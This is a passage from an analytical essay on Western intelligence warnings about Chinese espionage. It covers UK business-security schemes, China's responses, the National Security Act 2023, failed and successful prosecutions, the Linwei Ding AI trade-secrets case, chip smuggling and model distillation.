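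In July 2025 Britain also launched a scheme to subsidise security reviews for up to 500 small and medium-sized firms, with each firm paying £500 and the government £2,500. An approved expert visits the firm, writes a report and checks progress six months later. The scheme was still on NPSA's website in April 2026, along with separate guidance for companies and investors. The Department for Business and Trade now also runs an Economic Security Advisory Service, which it was piloting in September 2025.

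### Do firms follow the advice?

The figure most favourable to the agencies comes from MI5's own survey of universities. McCallum said in Palo Alto that 84 per cent of those that had received the Trusted Research guidance had changed how they made decisions. The survey left out universities that had not received the guidance, and the changes could be anything from a new form to a cancelled partnership.

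NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024) reported that more than 500 British technology firms had used an official tool to draw up a security action plan. There is no matching count of firms that carried out their plans.

The UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, which announced the reviews in July 2025, gives less encouraging figures: some 39 per cent of companies had only one protective or cyber security measure in place, and 55 per cent did not screen new staff before hiring them. The government did not describe the companies behind these numbers. The announcement also quotes a minister as saying that 98 per cent of businesses lacked the knowledge to identify threats, but later reports that 98 per cent of firms in a 2023 trial said they now had enough knowledge to do so. One of these figures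 may be a garbled version of the other, so the minister's is best ignored.

The Portsmouth researchers returned to fake profiles with a larger survey of 2,000 people. More than half were not confident they could spot one, and 22 per cent did not understand what counted as confidential information. The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025) concludes that leaving people to police themselves "isn’t working well", and calls for better training and for rules to make the platforms act. The survey shows that many professionals remain unprepared three years after the app's launch. It did not test the app, whose users may be more careful than other people.

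Even a careful organisation can miss connections that a partner hides. On 30 September 2026, MI5 warned that more than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects funded by the China General Technology Research Institute, including some on AI, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). MI5 said the institute funded research for the MSS. It accepted that many of the people and universities involved had acted in good faith because the institute had hidden its links to the MSS, according to China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026). Some may have made every check that Trusted Research recommends and found nothing wrong.

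## How China and others responded, and what has happened since

Within a day, China's foreign ministry and its embassies in London and Washington rejected the accusations without discussing any particular case.

Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, gave the fullest response at his briefing on 7 July 2022, which the ministry published as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on July 7, 2022* (2022). He accused Wray of smearing China and called the United States the biggest threat to world peace. He said that MI5 and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, were "experts on planting spies" who projected their own conduct onto China. When a reporter then pressed him on McCallum's specific allegations, Zhao called them far-fetched, dismissed all the cases together as "pure shadow chasing" and compared the British to a thief crying "stop thief".

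The Chinese Embassy in the UK's *Embassy spokesperson's remarks on the wrong comments related to China* (2022) used the same two images, so the two offices probably shared a script. The embassy added that Western agencies were spreading lies to cover up their own eavesdropping, theft and subversion. In Washington, the embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu focused on hacking, saying China would "never encourage, support or condone cyber attacks", according to RTHK's *Beijing rejects US, UK claims of Chinese espionage* (2022). Foley & Lardner told its clients that the Washington embassy also called China a victim of such attacks and accused the United States of mass online surveillance.

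The timing may partly explain why China responded so sharply. The American and Chinese foreign ministers were due to meet two days later, according to *China lashes out at US, British intelligence services*, an Associated Press report published by Courthouse News.

### How well Beijing's arguments hold up

Zhao's claim that the charges were groundless is the easiest to test, and it does not hold for at least one case. An American jury had convicted Xu Yanjun after a public trial eight months before Zhao spoke. Zhao could have disputed the verdict, but he did not mention Xu.

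*An imaginary enemy in spy chief's eyes* (2022), published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, complained more narrowly that Wray "offered no evidence". That is a fair criticism of the claims that outsiders can't check, such as Wray's comparison of hacking programmes and McCallum's story of the British aviation expert. But a blanket denial is no easier to check, and Beijing could have said more, for instance by naming the owners of Futures Aerospace or explaining why the company dropped its deal with Smith's Harlow.

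Zhao made a better argument that day in answering another question, about an American warning that China was trying to manipulate state and local officials. He quoted a Chinese saying about a man who loses his axe and suspects his neighbour of stealing it. Someone who expects theft will see it in ordinary behaviour. The China Initiative gives this argument some support, since most of the academics indicted under it were not accused of theft. But the argument doesn't explain the case of Xu, who asked an engineer to copy the files from his work computer.

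Zhao and the London embassy both attributed the accusations to a "Cold War" mentality. Security agencies gain money and influence when the public is afraid, and McCallum was planning to expand MI5's work on China. This motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the agencies' claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. The "Cold War" label also fits McCallum poorly, because he told the same audience that Chinese students were good for Britain and that firms could go on dealing with China.

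Zhao's remarks about American wars were even less relevant, because a British engineering firm can lose its designs to a Chinese buyer even if the United States is the greater danger to peace. He said the United States had been at peace for only 16 years of its history, then quoted a researcher who thought it got into a conflict "every 15 years or so", which is hard to reconcile with the first figure.

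### Spying for the state and stealing for companies

The charge that Western agencies also spy is true. The United States usually replies that governments may spy to protect themselves but should not steal from foreign companies to help their own. A 2014 directive by President Obama forbade US agencies to collect trade secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage. In September 2015 Xi Jinping accepted a similar rule for hacking, when he and Obama each promised that their governments would not carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. By that standard, American eavesdropping on foreign governments doesn't excuse breaking into a company to copy its products.

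In practice, the two kinds of spying are harder to separate. Documents that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. American officials replied that they gathered economic intelligence but did not pass secrets to American firms, a claim outsiders cannot verify. British law lets MI6 and GCHQ work for the country's economic well-being as well as its security. A trade negotiator who has read the other side's instructions may win better terms for exporters, even if no exporter sees a stolen document.

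Chinese industry makes it even harder to distinguish spying for national security from stealing for commercial gain. If a state-owned company builds both airliners and military aircraft, an intelligence officer who steals an engine design for it can say he is serving national defence. The rule against commercial espionage also suits rich countries, because their companies already own much of the technology worth stealing.

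These doubts weaken the West's claim to be behaving better than China, but they don't make the advice to companies any worse, because GE would have lost the same secrets whether the people Xu worked for wanted them for civilian or military use.

### Reactions in Britain and America

In Britain, Johnson's fall drew attention away from the speech. The Washington Examiner commentator who had described Britain's shift on China correctly predicted a furious reply from Beijing. He also thought Washington should speed up a trade deal with Britain, which stood to lose Chinese business by siding with the Americans. Foley & Lardner told its clients that businesses tended to concentrate on protecting personal information, while a foreign state might value their intellectual property more.

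Both directors stressed that they meant the Communist Party and the Chinese state, not Chinese people. Stallard thought this important because anti-Asian hate crimes had risen in both countries since the start of the pandemic. But most of the people Xu approached had some connection to China, and a company guided by this pattern will look hardest at its Chinese employees, whatever the directors said. Foley & Lardner advised watching for internal threats from all employees, which is fairer and more sensible, since McCallum's examples included a German and a NATO scientist in Estonia.

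Quimbre (2023), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, set out the worry about research more fully in *Educating academics will ease UK universities' foreign influence crisis*. She wrote that the China Initiative had discouraged international work, driven Chinese scientists out of the United States and cast suspicion on all Chinese scholars. She still thought the threat to British universities was real. A foreign service could use academics' contacts and knowledge of their field, although some academics believed they had nothing left to steal because they published everything. She recommended teaching researchers about the risks, partly because many of the routes for passing on technology were legal or nearly so. Technology sometimes passed through alumni networks, for example, where most conversations were probably innocent.

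Another obstacle was that British universities depended on Chinese students' fees. Quimbre cited a study which found that students from countries such as India were unlikely to replace them soon.

McCallum spoke about China again in November 2022, in a speech MI5 published as *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022). He repeated that the danger came from authoritarian regimes, not from the people living under them. He added that Chinese people abroad were themselves targets, citing the apparent violence against a pro-democracy protester outside the Chinese consulate in Manchester. On the same day, ministers used the National Security and Investment Act to order the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Britain's largest semiconductor plant, whose purchase had worried American officials in July.

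### A new law and a failed prosecution

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers with access to secret evidence, published its report on China in July 2023. It found that China had penetrated every sector of the British economy and called the resources devoted to the problem "completely inadequate". These findings give McCallum's account only limited support, because much of the committee's information came from the agencies it oversees. The committee had taken most of its evidence by the end of 2020, so its criticism applied mainly to policy before the London speech.

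In the same month Parliament passed the National Security Act 2023. The Act made it a crime to assist a foreign intelligence service in activities in Britain, which closed much of the gap McCallum had complained about in 2021. It also made it an offence to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power or to benefit one, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. This offence applies only if the person acts without authority, so it would not have protected Smith's Harlow, which agreed to teach Futures what it knew.

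The Act also set up a register on which people must declare certain work for foreign states. When the register opened in July 2025, ministers placed Russia and Iran, but not China, in its stricter tier.

The new offences came too late to be used in the best-known Chinese spying case of these years. Police had arrested Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, in March 2023, and prosecutors charged them under the 1911 espionage law. They were accused of passing China information that could harm British interests, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both denied it. Prosecutors dropped the charges in September 2025, just before the trial, because they lacked evidence that China was a threat to national security, according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese spies pose threat to UK ‘every day’* (2025).

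The 1911 law concerned information useful to an "enemy", and prosecutors wanted the government to provide evidence that China had been a threat at the time of the alleged acts. Three years earlier, the head of MI5 had called China's ruling party the most game-changing challenge his service faced, but he said so in a speech at Thames House, not in testimony. PBS's *UK’s MI5 chief calls China a security threat as officials trade blame* (2025) reported that the government, the prosecutors and the opposition, which had been in power until 2024, blamed one another for the case's failure.

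McCallum made his frustration plain. Asked whether Chinese state actors threatened national security, he answered "yes they do, every day" (The New Arab, *MI5 chief says China a daily threat to UK's security*). The 2023 Act refers to a "foreign power" instead of an enemy, so this problem should not recur in cases brought under it.

Prosecutors have since had more success. McCallum said in October 2026 that a case earlier that year had produced the "first ever convictions for national security offences" linked to Beijing, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). The News International's *MI5 intelligence chief Ken McCallum issues stark warning over threats facing UK* (2026) adds that the authorities were using the Act widely against China, Iran and Russia.

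### What MI5's newer figures measure

MI5's figures have kept rising, but few of the later ones are about China alone. In 2024 McCallum said that state-threat investigations had risen by 48 per cent in a year, according to The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?*. A year later he said the number of individuals under investigation had risen by 35 per cent, according to Hull and Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025). The two increases can't be multiplied together, because the first counts investigations and the second counts people, and the number of people in an investigation varies.

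In October 2026 he said that the state-threat caseload had quadrupled over a decade, and that MI5 was devoting more resources to such threats than it had during the Cold War. That is growth of about 15 per cent a year. The sevenfold rise in Chinese cases he had announced in London took only four years, which suggests that MI5 had been doing rather little on China before 2018.

Much of the later growth seems to come from countries other than China. By 2026 McCallum was calling Russia "aggressor number one", and the arson and sabotage plots he described were mostly Russian or Iranian. His language on China had become more diplomatic. In the 2025 speech he spoke of a "steady stream" of attempts to lure British academics into passing on technology. He left the policy to ministers, but saw good security reasons for maintaining a substantive relationship with Beijing, because it would let Britain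 push back harder when China crossed a line.

### Stolen AI secrets

Wray left the FBI in January 2025, after Donald Trump chose Kash Patel to replace him. A theft that began while Wray was still publicly making his case shows how hard it can be to prove his claims about the Chinese state.

According to prosecutors cited in Courthouse News, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, less than seven weeks before the London speech. He uploaded more than 500 files over the following year, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. During this time, a Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief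 technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said its documents described plans to copy and improve Google's system for China's needs.

A jury convicted the former Google engineer in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

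In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria had ruled before the trial that a benefit to China as a country, or to Ding himself, would not be enough. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found nothing at the trial to indicate that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

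The judge upheld the theft convictions, finding sufficient evidence for them, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Each conviction carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500.

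Wray had told companies to think of Chinese intelligence and the military as "silent partners" in any Chinese firm. That may be sensible advice for a company, which can turn down a partner on suspicion alone, but a court needs evidence about the defendant. British prosecutors would face a similar problem under the trade-secrets offence in the 2023 Act, which also requires a link to a foreign power.

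Chhabria had already expressed doubts about the prosecution's motives in April 2025. While indicating that he would probably let the espionage charges go ahead, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Critics had made the same complaint about the China Initiative, though in this case the defendant had actually stolen something.

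### Chips and copied models

Other American complaints about Chinese AI in 2026 were not about theft in the same sense. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions two, smuggled chips and copied models.

Three months after the London speech, the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has since changed the limits several times. Smugglers who evade the limits break export law, but they usually pay for the chips, and the manufacturer loses no secrets and may profit. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an employee of the chipmaker Nvidia in a smuggling investigation. Chinese companies can also rent computing power on chips that stay in another country, though whether this is legal depends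 on the licensing rules at the time.

The dispute over models concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. A developer opens accounts with an American company, sends the company's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

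A developer can distill a model without breaking into a computer or copying the original model's weights. AI companies generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, so a developer who does this is probably breaking a contract, and may be committing fraud if it uses false accounts. It is much less clear that the answers are trade secrets, since the company sells them to anyone with an account. The closest comparison in McCallum's speech is Smith's Harlow, which also sold a customer what it needed to manage without the company, although Smith's Harlow knew it was teaching the customer.
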